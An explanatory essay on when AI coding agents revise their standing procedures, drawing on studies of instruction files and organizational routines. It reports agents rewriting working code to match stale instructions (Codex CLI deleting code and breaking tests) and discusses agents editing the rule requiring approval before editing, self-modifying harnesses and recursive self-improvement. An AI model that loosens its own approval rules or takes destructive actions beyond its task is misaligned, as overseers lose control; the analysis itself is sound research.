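# When AI agents should revise their own standing procedures, and who should approve the changes

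## What counts as a standing procedure, in an organization and in an AI agent

A standing procedure is an instruction or pattern of work that applies to future cases until someone changes it. Organizations rely on such procedures, for example to hand over patients between hospital shifts or to reimburse travel expenses. AI agents are programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by running commands and editing files. They now have standing procedures too, mostly in plain text that they can often edit themselves. Organizations have long had to decide when a procedure should change and who should approve the change, and the same questions now apply to agents.

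Suppose a coding agent reads a project's instruction file at the start of every session, and one line in the file gives the command that runs the project's tests. The agent runs the command and gets an error because somebody renamed the script a month ago. It can look up the new name and run the tests that way, but the next session will hit the same error. It can rewrite the line, and every later session will then use the new command, even if it's wrong. Or it can leave the line alone and report the error to a person, who may or may not fix it.

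Small repairs of this kind are ordinary. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2,303 instruction files, reproduces one from the software project Mastra. The edit replaced `pnpm setup` with `pnpm run setup` on a line that describes the command as a required first step.

A broken command produces an error, but an outdated convention doesn't, and an agent that reports one may still follow it. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention (printing messages, say) while all the existing code used another (logging them). They then had two agents add a feature to each project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway.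 OpenAI's Codex CLI mentioned it in 2 of 80 runs, and in 20 runs it rewrote existing code to match the outdated file. Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file to give existing code precedence over documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

### The three aspects of a routine

Researchers who study organizations define routines as repetitive, recognizable patterns of interdependent actions carried out by several actors. In *What Is Routine Dynamics?*, Feldman, Pentland and colleagues trace the idea to Frederick Taylor, who in 1911 urged managers to find the best way of doing a task and teach it to workers. By the 1950s, Herbert Simon and James March were treating routines as a way to save attention, because a firm can meet a familiar stimulus with a learned response instead of searching for one again. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter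 added in 1982 that routines store what an organization knows and serve as truces among people whose interests differ.

People do not always execute routines as designed, though much of the economic work that followed assumed they do. Drawing on observation, Brian Pentland and Henry Rueter reported in 1994 that people performed routines with more variety than earlier work had acknowledged, and Martha Feldman found in 2000 that routines were themselves a source of change. Feldman and Pentland built on these findings in 2003 by distinguishing two aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the general idea of the routine, what people have in mind when they speak of "how we do hiring". The performative aspect is what particular people do at a particular time and place. Researchers in this tradition separately use the term "artifacts" for the texts, forms and software that describe or prescribe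 the routine.

Any of the three can change while the others stay the same. Suppose an office reimburses travel expenses using a one-page form, which the traveller fills in and the manager signs before accounts pays. If the manager is ill and a colleague signs instead, one performance has changed, but the form and everyone's idea of how expenses work have not. If head office issues a new form with a box for a project code, and staff leave the box empty and accounts pays anyway, only the artifact has changed. After a case of fraud, staff may come to see the manager's signature as a check on false claims rather than a courtesy. The form and the steps are then the same, but the general idea has changed, which will matter the next time somebody suggests dropping the signature.

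For an agent, the artifact is the instruction file and the performance is one session's work. The ostensive aspect, or general idea of the procedure, is harder to identify. Feldman and colleagues count familiarity among the marks of a routine, meaning that participants have been through it before and draw on that experience. But according to Anthropic's documentation, each Claude Code session "begins with a fresh context window" (the text available to the model). Any such idea the agent has must come from its training, stored notes, or what it has read since the session started. So the written procedure probably influences an agent more than it influences experienced office staff, who can know that a form is out of date and ignore it.

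The experiment by Xu and Wu fits this reading, since the agents could see current practice in the code and still followed the file. Xu and Wu attribute this to how the model receives each one. The file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give lower priority so that text hidden in a web page cannot redirect them.

### What an agent's procedures consist of

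An instruction file is only one of the places where an agent's standing procedures are kept. The table lists six, based on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Details vary by product.

| Kind | Who can usually write to it in 2026 | When an edit takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: the opening instructions to the model | The agent's maker; in some products a user can append text | At the next launch |
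| Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md | Developers, an organization's administrators, and the agent itself if asked or permitted | Usually at the next session |
| Skills: stored procedures for one kind of task, often with scripts | Experts and developers; increasingly, models | The next time the agent loads the skill |
| Stored memory: notes from earlier sessions | The agent; the user can edit or delete them | At the next session, or when the agent opens the note |
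| The surrounding program: tools, permissions, the loop that runs the model | The maker, and administrators and users through settings; in a few systems, the agent | After an update or restart; some settings apply at once |
| Model weights: the numbers fixed in training | The model's developer | When a new version of the model replaces the old one |

The table omits instructions typed into the chat because they are not standing procedures. They can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation to save space, and they do not carry over to a new session. Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk after condensing a conversation, so an edit made halfway through a session can take effect before the session ends, but Codex assembles its instructions once per run.

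Skills have the most explicit definition. Zhou and colleagues write a skill as *S* = (*M*, *R*, *C*), where *M* is the main instruction document, *R* is a set of supporting resources such as templates or scripts, and *C* is the conditions under which the agent should retrieve and apply the skill. *C* matters for revision because widening it changes what the agent does in future cases, even if every step of the skill stays the same. People write some skills from professional experience, and agents distil others from records of their own past runs.

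Memory is the only store that the agent fills on its own initiative. In Claude Code it is on by default for local sessions, and the agent decides what to keep: the user's preferences, corrections, ongoing decisions, and pointers to outside information. The program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, at the start of each conversation. The notes stay on one machine.

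Unlike the other stores, the surrounding program sets limits that the model's output cannot override. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the program enforces permission rules, while an instruction file affects what the agent attempts but not what the program allows. In the mode that reviews every action, the agent can write only in the folder where it started and that folder's subfolders, unless someone gives explicit permission. A project's instruction file is normally in that starting folder, so this limit does not stop the agent from changing its own procedures.

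Some developers also want agents to be able to change the program they run in. The Chinese commentary *DeepSeek Harness 真正赌的不是插件，而是AI 能不能修改自己* (王, 2026) describes DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running agents that was still a developer preview in August 2026. It includes functions that let an agent inspect the program it is running in and attach new components to it.

Changes in these outer layers can alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tested agents as they were given more tools, skills and specialist helper agents. Some got worse at tasks they had already solved. In the worst case, the score for retaining earlier abilities was −34.7%, even though the model's weights had not changed.

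Weights fit this list less neatly because nobody can open them and read a rule. But they hold work habits, such as how to break a task into steps, that persist until the developer trains them away. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) distinguishes a model that rewrites its own weights directly from one that improves the training pipeline and deployment system, and so helps to produce a better successor. Both differ from an agent correcting a line in a text file.

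### How long instruction files are, what they hold, and how often people edit them

Instruction files are the easiest of the six kinds to study because thousands of projects publish theirs. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected files for three coding agents from 1,925 repositories (project folders with their recorded history). The median length was 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for GitHub Copilot and about 336 for Codex. In a sample of 332 files read by hand, 75.9% gave instructions on testing, 70.8% gave instructions on implementation details such as code style, and 68.1% described the system's architecture. Fewer covered security (14.8%) or performance (14.5%).

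A year later, Zarzycki (2026) made a larger count in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checking 22,854 popular and active repositories and finding an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the top level of 26.3%. The median text was 818 words, but this does not show that individual files doubled in length, because the count covers only well-known projects and combines a project's two files when each has its own content. On average, 52.6% of the statements in a repository were rules and 29.8% were descriptions, while the rest were references such as commands and links. Language models classified the statements. They agreed with the one human reviewer about four times in five on whether a statement was a rule or a description, and much less often on its topic.

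The difference between rules and descriptions matters for revision. A description such as "The test command is such-and-such" can become false when the project changes, but no fact about the code can make a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit" false. Instruction files often phrase descriptions as commands, which makes them look like rules.

How often people edit these files depends heavily on whose files one counts:

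- Zarzycki found that 81.8% of the instruction texts in popular projects had changed since their creation.
- In the earlier sample of Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, between 59% and 67% of files, depending on the agent, had more than one commit (a recorded change), typically one to three days apart.
- Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, found a median of two recorded changes and one author per file, with only a single change for 40.4%. Their histories come from a dataset of changes that coding agents submitted, so edits made by other routes are missing.
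- Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which nobody had ever modified 73.8% of the files.

Popular open-source projects, then, probably give too favorable a picture. When edits happen, they mostly add text. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined 100 later commits by hand and found that 66 added instructions and 32 altered existing ones, while deletions were rarer.

Agents already make some of these edits. In Zarzycki's count, 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched instruction files carried a coding agent's signature. Many tools leave no signature, so the share of AI-assisted edits is higher. A signature also does not show which words the agent wrote or whether a person read them before the commit.

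A project may also have more than one written procedure for the same work. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from projects that keep files for several agents, and found that 16.1% of the pairs gave guidance that would lead to different behaviour. In the location-tracking application Dawarich, for example, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md prescribe different tools for checking JavaScript formatting. None of the pairs was flatly contradictory, and half covered different parts of the project, so some of the differences may be deliberate.

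### Deviation, revision, and the rules for revising

An agent that works around the problem once by using a different test command has deviated from the procedure but left it unchanged. An agent that rewrites the line has made a lasting revision. Reporting the fault is neither, since the old line remains in force while someone else decides. Claude Code's prompt audit follows this last pattern. It searches the instruction files for outdated content, including references to commands that no longer exist, and proposes edits, but Anthropic designed it to change nothing until the user asks.

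A change revises a standing procedure if it affects how later cases are handled, whichever file it is saved in. Suppose the agent runs the tests with the new command and saves a note about it to memory, but leaves the instruction file alone. The next session on that machine may well follow the note, while a colleague's agent on another machine, without the note, will run into the old error. The agent has revised the procedure for some of its future sessions, and anyone who reviews only the instruction file will not notice.

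A revision can also change the rules for revising. For example, an agent's instruction file might contain the line "ask before editing this file", and after a run of approved corrections, the agent might propose replacing it with "fix broken commands without asking". The replacement changes no test command, but if it is adopted, the agent will no longer have to ask before fixing broken ones. Organization theorists call procedures that change operating routines "meta-routines", and Feldman and colleagues report that one school of researchers uses them to explain how firms adapt.

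Writers on AI make a similar distinction. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) separates updates to memory, skills and agent design from "editable improvers", where the method of producing updates can itself be changed. It finds that existing systems have improved that method only in limited settings. *从Agent进化到个人成长* (Huxiu, 2026), an essay that compares agents with organizations, places the question of who verifies a change at the deepest of four levels. It argues that a change at that level needs a check independent of whoever makes it, or the system will get around its own rules.

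In coding projects, rules of this kind tend to appear in the text they govern. Zarzycki found rules about the instruction files themselves in 52.7% of repositories, though these rules don't necessarily cover who may edit the files. Shanto and colleagues found sections on maintenance or when to update in 36.6% of AGENTS.md files and 39.7% of CLAUDE.md files. An agent with permission to edit the file can therefore edit the rule about editing it, unless something outside the text, such as a permission setting in the surrounding program, prevents it.

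Standing procedures matter more for agents than for human staff. A clerk reads the manual in the first week and then works from experience and from watching colleagues, but an agent rereads the text every session, so a wrong line does damage each time. Many copies of the agent also share that text. Xu and Wu point out that the same mistake recurs for every agent and every team member until someone corrects the file. A bad revision would spread just as widely. Edits also take almost no effort, since nobody has to be retrained or persuaded. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) had models rewrite expert-written skills for thirty rounds without any tasks or feedback, and agents that used the results scored 15 points lower on average on one benchmark.

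## Ossification: why written rules outlast their reasons

Leaving a procedure unchanged can do harm, as can changing it badly. A procedure ossifies when people keep following it after its reason has lapsed or been forgotten. Suppose receptionists at one clinic started printing every appointment because the booking software used to crash, and they still do so after the clinic has bought reliable software. At a second clinic, the software still crashes twice a year, so the reason for printing still holds, but nobody can state it because everyone who remembers the last crash has left. Receptionists at both clinics print appointments because the manual requires it, and neither group can tell whether the reason still holds.

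A procedure is stable in a healthy way when it stays in force because its reason still applies and somebody can say what that reason is. Its age does not show whether this is the case. Osadchiy's (2011) research review, *The Dynamics of Formal Organization*, notes that written rules help specialists coordinate and preserve information. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, warn that an organization that keeps adjusting its routines never keeps one version long enough to learn whether it works, so the changes tend towards random drift. A good record does not prove that a routine is sound, because when times are so good that almost any routine would succeed, people credit the one they happen to use.

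### Habit, competency traps and forgotten reasons

People keep some procedures out of habit. Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, had pairs of people play a card game repeatedly and watched such habits form. Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs and 40 games, and sets out the rules. The six cards are the two, three and four of a red suit and of a black suit. Each player holds one card, one lies on a target, one lies face up and two lie face down. The players win by getting the red two onto the target. At each turn, a player swaps the card in hand for one on the board, or passes. One player may swap with the target only if the colour of the card there stays the same, and the other only if the number does. Neither player sees the other's card, and the pair earns more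 the faster it finishes.

If the black four is on the target, the pair has two ways to win. The colour player can put the black two there, and the number player can then exchange it for the red two. Or the number player can put down the red four, and the colour player can exchange that for the red two. The quicker way depends on where the cards are.

Pairs soon developed interlocking sequences of moves. Cohen and Bacdayan argue that each player stores part of the sequence in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which is fast, largely automatic and hard to put into words. Cohen (2012), in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action*, recalls that experienced players got their next card ready while waiting for a move they knew was coming. Such habits fade slowly, and people sometimes carry them into situations where they don't belong. Cohen's favourite example is a shipload of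 Russian soldiers ordered to land unnoticed in Havana. They put on civilian clothes as instructed, then formed ranks on the dock and marched away.

In *Target-the-Two*, Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022) later tested when habit hurts performance by giving a one-player version of the game to 480 people at a music festival in southern Italy. In the first 16 hands the same strategy was always best. In the next 16 the cards were random, and on average each strategy was best half the time. Some players, including some who had mastered the familiar strategy, kept using it when it was no longer best. But players who had not mastered the first phase did better by sticking to the familiar strategy, since those who explored were slower and missed the best strategy in several hands. Among players who had mastered the first phase, those who explored also took longer but needed fewer moves. So a fixed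 routine helped the weaker players and mainly held back those who could have found something better.

An organization may also keep using an inferior procedure after openly comparing it with a better one. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. The organization gets good results from the inferior procedure, so it uses it more and becomes better at it, and never gets enough practice with the superior one to make switching worthwhile. Levitt and March cite a learning curve from aircraft production that shows how large the disadvantage of less practice can be. The labour cost of the *n*th airframe was roughly Cₙ = C₁n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the cost of the first and *a* measures how fast people learn.

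Suppose an office procedure follows the same curve with *a* = 0.3. The old procedure took 100 minutes the first time and takes about 13 after 1,000 cases. A new one takes 60 minutes the first time and always takes 40% less time than the old one did with the same amount of practice. After twenty cases it takes 24 minutes, so a manager who runs a twenty-case trial will keep the old procedure, although the new one would match it after about 180 cases.

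Levitt and March expect such traps mainly where newer procedures are better than older ones, as in a developing technology. The trap is less likely when the new procedure is much better, or when its users improve at it quickly. An AI agent's weights stay fixed between sessions, so it doesn't get quicker at a procedure by repeating it. But a team that has spent months adding scripts and warnings to a skill has made an investment similar to practice, and a new alternative will probably look worse on its first trial.

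Organizations can also lose track of why a rule exists. Levitt and March observe that routines pass on the lessons of experience without the history behind them. A newcomer learns what to do, but not which accident or complaint led to it. Recording that history takes time, so organizations leave much of it out. A manager who doesn't know why a rule exists can't tell whether it is safe to drop, and keeping it for one more day does little harm. Some rules also gain advocates because enforcing them becomes somebody's job.

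### How written rules accumulate in organizations

Written rules leave dated records, so researchers can trace each one from its creation to its repeal. James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou did this for Stanford University's rules. In their account, outside events such as new government regulations prompt changes, people revise rules as they gain experience with them, and a change to one rule requires adjustments to others. Rule-makers have limited attention and focus on one area until they tire of it, so a rule elsewhere can last for years only because nobody has reviewed it.

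This research supplied the method for *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a study of agents' instruction files. The study cites Schulz's 1998 finding that organizations create new rules more slowly as rules accumulate, which suggests that a rulebook's growth slows by itself. One likely reason is that staff can apply existing rules to new problems, which, as Osadchiy notes, helps keep those rules in place.

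Organizations do revise their rules. In a study cited by Osadchiy, Beck and Kieser counted 246 personnel rules at a German bank and 655 changes to them in eighteen years. If all the rules existed throughout, each rule changed about once every seven years on average.

Legal rules can even shrink. Over 90 years, one regional water law repeatedly expanded slowly and then collapsed suddenly, ending with fewer sections and less text. Court rulings, changes in political parties and shocks such as war drove the expansion, most of which came from revisions to existing sections rather than from new ones. The law became tighter and its sections more specialized, so a collapse need not make a law worse.

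### How instruction files grow and shrink

Chakrabarti split every version of the instruction files in 1,867 public repositories into single instructions and matched these from one version to the next, which produced 247,694 instruction lifetimes. The number of instructions in a file rose by 226% on average.

A minority of fast-growing files pulls that average up. The median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%. Among repositories with several versions, 64.3% gained instructions and 26.6% lost them. The median file held 39 instructions at the end of its history, and a tenth of files held 131 or more.

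People usually remove instructions in bulk. Of roughly 125,000 removals, 67.2% came in wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least 75% of a file's instructions. A typical rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and 30.6% of rewrites left the file empty. In the titles of these commits, 5.0% of developers mentioned that the file had grown too long, and none mentioned that it had stopped working.

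In the 52 files with a long enough history before and after a rewrite, the median count fell by 73.1% at the rewrite and then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before. This pattern resembles that of the water law, but without the slowdown that Schulz found. Doubling the length of an instruction file was associated with about 10% more additions per commit.

### Why forgetting makes a file grow without bound

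Chakrabarti attributes ossification to maintainers forgetting why instructions are there. A maintainer who knows the reason for a line can check whether it still applies, but one who doesn't has to try the file without it. Trying lines one at a time can mislead. If two lines both tell the agent to run the tests, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both does. Maintainers can add a line without this work, but to check removals thoroughly they would have to try every combination of lines, which is 2³⁹ (about 550 billion) for a file of 39 instructions.

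A short model makes the argument exact. Let *a* be an instruction's age, counted in commits to the file, and define:

- ρ(a), the probability that a maintainer can still recover the reason at age *a*;
- s(a), the probability that the instruction is superfluous at that age;
- h(a), the probability that someone deletes it at that age, given that it has survived so far.

A careful maintainer deletes a line only after recovering its reason and finding the line superfluous, so h(a) ≈ ρ(a)s(a). Chakrabarti assumes that recall decays geometrically, ρ(a) = e⁻ᵇᵃ, which means that it falls by the same fraction with every commit. The share of instructions that survive to age *a* is then

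S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a)).

If people add A instructions per commit, the expected size of the file after *t* commits is A × [S(0) + S(1) + … + S(t − 1)], where S(a) is the probability that an instruction is still in the file *a* commits after it was added, and S(0) = 1. The file levels off only if this sum does, which requires S(a) to fall to zero.

With geometric forgetting, S(a) doesn't fall to zero. Since s(a) is at most 1, the deletion probabilities are no larger than e⁻ᵇ, e⁻²ᵇ, e⁻³ᵇ and so on, so their total is finite. Because each probability is also below 1, the product S(a) levels off above zero, at a value written S∞. That share of all the instructions ever written stays forever, and the file gains about A × S∞ instructions with every commit.

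For example, suppose that 20% of the surviving instructions are superfluous, whatever their age. Suppose also that maintainers always remember the reason for a line at the first commit after it was added, and that their chance of remembering it halves with each later commit.

| Commit after creation | Chance of recalling the reason | Chance of deletion | Share still in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
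| 1st | 100% | 20% | 80.0% |
| 2nd | 50% | 10% | 72.0% |
| 3rd | 25% | 5% | 68.4% |
| 4th | 12.5% | 2.5% | 66.7% |
| 5th | 6.25% | 1.25% | 65.9% |
| Long run | near 0% | near 0% | 65.0% |

With ten additions per commit, this file eventually grows by about 6.5 instructions per commit and holds roughly 657 after 100 commits. If the maintainers never forgot, the chance of deletion would stay at 20%, and the file would level off at 50 instructions, where ten deletions offset ten additions.

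Chakrabarti fits the model to the repositories and estimates that recall halves about every three commits (b = 0.222) and that 7.2% of instructions are superfluous. With those values, maintainers would keep 74.5% of instructions forever. But Chakrabarti excludes wholesale rewrites, reasoning that people who replace a whole file aren't judging each line. The estimate therefore applies only between rewrites, and most removals happen during rewrites.

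Whether the file grows without bound also depends on whether very old instructions continue to be deleted. A small constant deletion rate would eventually cap the file, though perhaps at a size too large to be useful. At 0.1% per commit, the file in the example would level off near 6,500 instructions.

Chakrabarti can fairly easily rule out one alternative to forgetting, which is that people delete instructions mainly because they have gone out of date. If that were so, deletion would become more likely with age, but it becomes less likely. An explanation based on quality is harder to rule out. People may delete poor instructions early and keep the better ones, which would make deletion rarer with age even if everybody remembered everything. By Chakrabarti's main method, a curve based on this idea fits far worse than geometric forgetting (a weighted R² of −0.48 against 0.82, where 1 is a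 perfect fit). By a second method the gap is much narrower, at 0.54 against 0.66.

Authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people did. This is consistent with authors remembering their reasons, but they may also feel freer to remove their own lines. Only 0.9% of instructions contained a phrase giving a reason, such as "because" or "so that". Files that had ever contained such a phrase were rewritten wholesale a third less often, after adjusting for size and age.

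### What happens when maintainers record their reasons

Since these histories show only correlations, Chakrabarti also ran an experiment. It used IFEval, a benchmark of tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. Chakrabarti hid the instructions of 184 tasks and had a maintainer model reconstruct them by trial and error. In each round, an executor model answered the task using the prompt written so far. A program checked two of the hidden requirements and returned a vague complaint for each failure, such as that the word count was off. The maintainer, which had no memory of earlier rounds, then added or deleted instructions. Both models were Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

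In one version of the experiment, the maintainer attached a comment to every change, recording the failure that prompted the change, a guess at the hidden requirement, the result that would refute the guess, and any guesses already ruled out. Later maintainers read these comments, but the executor never saw them.

After 51 rounds, the prompts without comments averaged 6.6 instructions, compared with 2.2 in the hidden originals, an excess of 211.3%. With comments, the excess was 1.4%. Both sets of prompts met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the extra instructions did not help meet more of them.

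In shorter control runs of 15 rounds, prompts exceeded the smallest set of instructions that worked by 56.0% without comments and 12.7% with them. The excess was 35.9% when maintainers wrote comments that nobody read afterwards, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from reading the reasons later. Comments taken from unrelated tasks brought the excess down to about zero, but those prompts met 5.1 percentage points fewer of the requirements, so a shorter prompt is not necessarily better. When Chakrabarti replaced the comments' fixed fields with a free-form narrative, 99.4% of the reduction in size disappeared.

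Comments helped more when the maintainer was more capable. In another 15-round test without comments, prompts maintained by Haiku 4.5 grew to 1.68 times their original length, while those maintained by the much stronger Opus 5 grew to 6.72 times. Comments shortened the Opus prompts the most and raised the share of requirements they met by 8.3 points.

These results give limited support for keeping a change record that states reasons. When given the hidden originals directly, the executor met 85.6% of the requirements, about twice what the Haiku 4.5 maintainers achieved. Opus 5 with comments reached only about 54%. Comments kept the prompts short but did not teach the maintainers everything the task required. The requirements also never changed, so no instruction could go out of date, and the superfluous ones were wrong guesses or duplicates. The experiment therefore bears on forgotten reasons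 but did not test reasons that no longer apply. Chakrabarti ran the 51-round comparison only once, and the excess without comments is uncertain by about 105 points either way.

### Agents that follow an outdated line

A recorded reason helps whoever maintains the file, but it does little for an agent that has already been given an outdated line and treats it as an order. Both agents that Xu and Wu tested mostly followed the outdated file over the existing code, and this held for both in 14 of the 16 kinds of convention. The exceptions were the handling of money and of configuration, where Claude Code followed the file less than half the time.

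Following the file sometimes broke working software. In the 20 runs in which Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file, it removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of them. Claude Code left existing code alone, but one of its replies listed the modules that "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. An agent that behaves this way works around the stale line without correcting it.

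Outdated lines are common. Xu and Wu cite a check of 356 public repositories, 23.0% of which had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. People can be slow to notice these lines even in busy projects. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a skill file still listed version 18 for 13 days. For 24 days, an instruction file in Codex CLI's own repository included a step for agents to update a deleted document.

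The sentence that reversed this behaviour gave existing code precedence and told agents to list every inconsistency in their final reply. With it, both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, and neither rewrote existing code. The tests passed in every run, compared with 89.4% of runs without the sentence.

The sentence gives good results only if the code is right, as it was in all 40 projects. A team halfway through a migration has the opposite problem, because the file states the new convention while most of the code still follows the old one. There the same sentence would probably lead agents to write more code in the old style, which would keep the outdated convention in the software instead of the file. With a short reason beside the line, such as "we are replacing print with logging", the agent would know which convention is newer. Even without a reason, the list of inconsistencies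 would show the team where the file and code disagree.

### Old rules that nobody can explain

Pruning also carries a risk, because a rule that nobody can explain may still encode a lesson. If the second clinic stopped making its printouts, for example, the receptionists would discover what they were for at the next crash. Levitt and March hold that routines keep the lessons of experience but lose the history. If they are right, many unexplained rules should still encode lessons.

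Chakrabarti's data allow a rough test. In 11 repositories whose maintainers had rewritten the instruction file wholesale, Haiku 4.5 attempted 37 real tasks from later in the projects' histories, using four versions of the file. Two other models judged how well the results followed the instructions that the rewrites had kept.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
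|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| After pruning by a model without recorded reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| After pruning by a model with reconstructed reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The rewrites cut about three-quarters of the text, and compliance fell even on the instructions that remained. Some of the deleted lines had apparently helped the agent follow the others, which favours the objection, but the evidence is weak. Compliance fell just as much with the model that pruned without reasons, which removed only 6.0% of the file, so the size of the cut does not explain the fall. Either those few lines were unusually important or 11 files are too few for a stable result. Chakrabarti also kept only tasks on which the agent followed at least one instruction under the old file, which biases the comparison towards that file. Because the judges ignored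 the deleted instructions, the scores measure neither the harm from losing a good rule nor the gain from losing an outdated one.

Developers restore some of the instructions they remove. Of the additions that restated an earlier instruction, 60% restored one removed in a rewrite. But rewrites account for 67.2% of all removals, so instructions removed in a rewrite returned about as often as those deleted individually. The 60% figure therefore does not show that developers are especially careless when they rewrite.

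The last row of the table shows a way to prune with less risk. A model first read up to 256 earlier commits and wrote down why each instruction existed and what had happened since. The pruning model then removed 17.1% of the file, nearly three times as much as a model that wasn't given the reasons, and compliance was 6.7 points higher than after the maintainers' own rewrites. If nobody remembers why a rule exists, that justifies searching the project's history before deleting it, but not keeping it forever.

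Such a search works less well for rules against rare accidents. These rules look unnecessary in an ordinary month, and the record may contain one relevant event or none. Chakrabarti's experiments did not cover instructions that seldom apply. Chakrabarti expects automated pruning to delete some instructions that had real reasons, and recommends involving a person in deletions and exempting instructions relevant to safety.

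## Drift: how practice changes without anyone deciding

Drift is a gradual change in what people or agents do, without anyone deciding to change the procedure. A rule can stay unchanged in the manual while people gradually stop following it.

Drift is different from error, workaround and learning. Suppose a hospital ward requires two nurses to check every dose of a dangerous drug. The practice has drifted if, over a year, the second check shrinks from reading the label to glancing at it, and then to just signing the form, and nobody can name the day it changed. If the second nurse misreads a label one night, that is an error, because she meant to do the check properly and would correct herself if she noticed. If no second nurse is free and the first one phones the pharmacist instead, that is a workaround, because she knowingly departs from the rule to get past an obstacle. If the ward tries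 two ways of checking, finds that reading the label aloud catches more mistakes and adopts it, the ward has learned something.

Drift overlaps with workarounds and copying errors. A workaround that nurses use every night becomes the way the ward does the check, and newcomers who copy the check as they last saw it done will also pass on any errors in it. The definition of drift includes changes for the better as well as for the worse.

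### Small changes in a university housing department

*Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change* (Feldman, 2000) describes changes that were mostly improvements. Feldman spent four years, and about 1,750 hours, with the student housing department of a large state university. She set out to study why routines stay the same and chose annual ones because she thought they were the least likely to change, but most of them were changing substantially.

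The directors of the residence halls, for example, changed how they charged for damaged rooms. Staff had often inspected rooms after the students left, and the parents paid the bill. The directors saw themselves as educators, and they complained that parents paid too easily and students never had to face what they had broken. One director drew up an inventory that staff and residents filled in together in the autumn and checked again before the residents moved out. Other directors began to adopt it in the second year of Feldman's study, and by the end all of them used it, even though it involved more people and meant making appointments at a busy time of year.

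The move-in routine changed for a different reason. Each year 10,000 students arrived at a dozen halls over three days and caused long traffic jams. A central administrator got the city police to make the streets one-way, and each family had thirty minutes to unload. Once traffic was moving, staff noticed that carpet sellers were blocking the entrances, and found them another site. Then the athletic department scheduled a home football game for the Saturday when students were due to arrive, so the housing department moved the date earlier.

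Feldman distinguishes three ways people respond to a routine's results. They repair the routine when it produces a bad result, expand it when an earlier change has made something new possible, and strive to improve it when the result still falls short of an ideal. Repair can end, but expanding and striving tend to continue because each success raises the standard.

Somebody decided on most of these changes, so they are only partly drift. Nobody chose their combined effect, which is clearest in hiring. The department took on about 350 students a year to live in the halls as staff, and each hall used to screen its own applicants. Almost everyone agreed that central screening would save time. It also made staff abilities more uniform, and central administrators used this to train specialists in problems such as eating disorders. Staff then began taking problems to the specialists instead of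 to the director of their hall, though nobody had proposed keeping directors uninformed. One director learned only at the end of the year that a resident apparently had bulimia, although two of his own staff and many residents had known about at least some of the resident's problems. Some directors, who wanted more varied teams, responded by bypassing the official hiring process, so practice in their halls no longer matched the procedure.

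Feldman warns that conditions in this department favoured change. The staff were mostly professionals with discretion, their supervisors supported new ideas, and they had a year between runs of a routine. She suggests that a more frequent routine might change faster, but might also be harder to change if the next run follows too soon. An agent that runs a procedure forty times a day has little time to reflect between runs unless somebody provides it.

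### Three accounts of drift towards an accident

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) how ordinary pressures can move an organization towards an accident. He pictured everyday work as moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, an unacceptable workload, and unsafe operation.

Managers ask for more output at lower cost to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid overwork. Both are reasonable, but both bring the work closer to being unsafe. People see costs and workload every day, but they rarely see how near an accident is, and a shortcut that does no harm gives them no reason to stop. Extra safeguards can hide the danger further, since a lapse in one has no visible effect while the others hold. Each group then judges its own shortcut safe on the assumption that everyone else's safeguards are intact,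 until eventually an ordinary slip gets past them all. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. People in ship design, harbour operations, cargo and scheduling had made separate decisions, and none of them could see how these would combine.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced a similar drift through NASA's paperwork in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the engineers who designed the joints expected hot gas never to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, noted that there was a backup ring behind it, and accepted the damage. Their decision was reasoned and based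 on tests, and the shuttle had returned safely.

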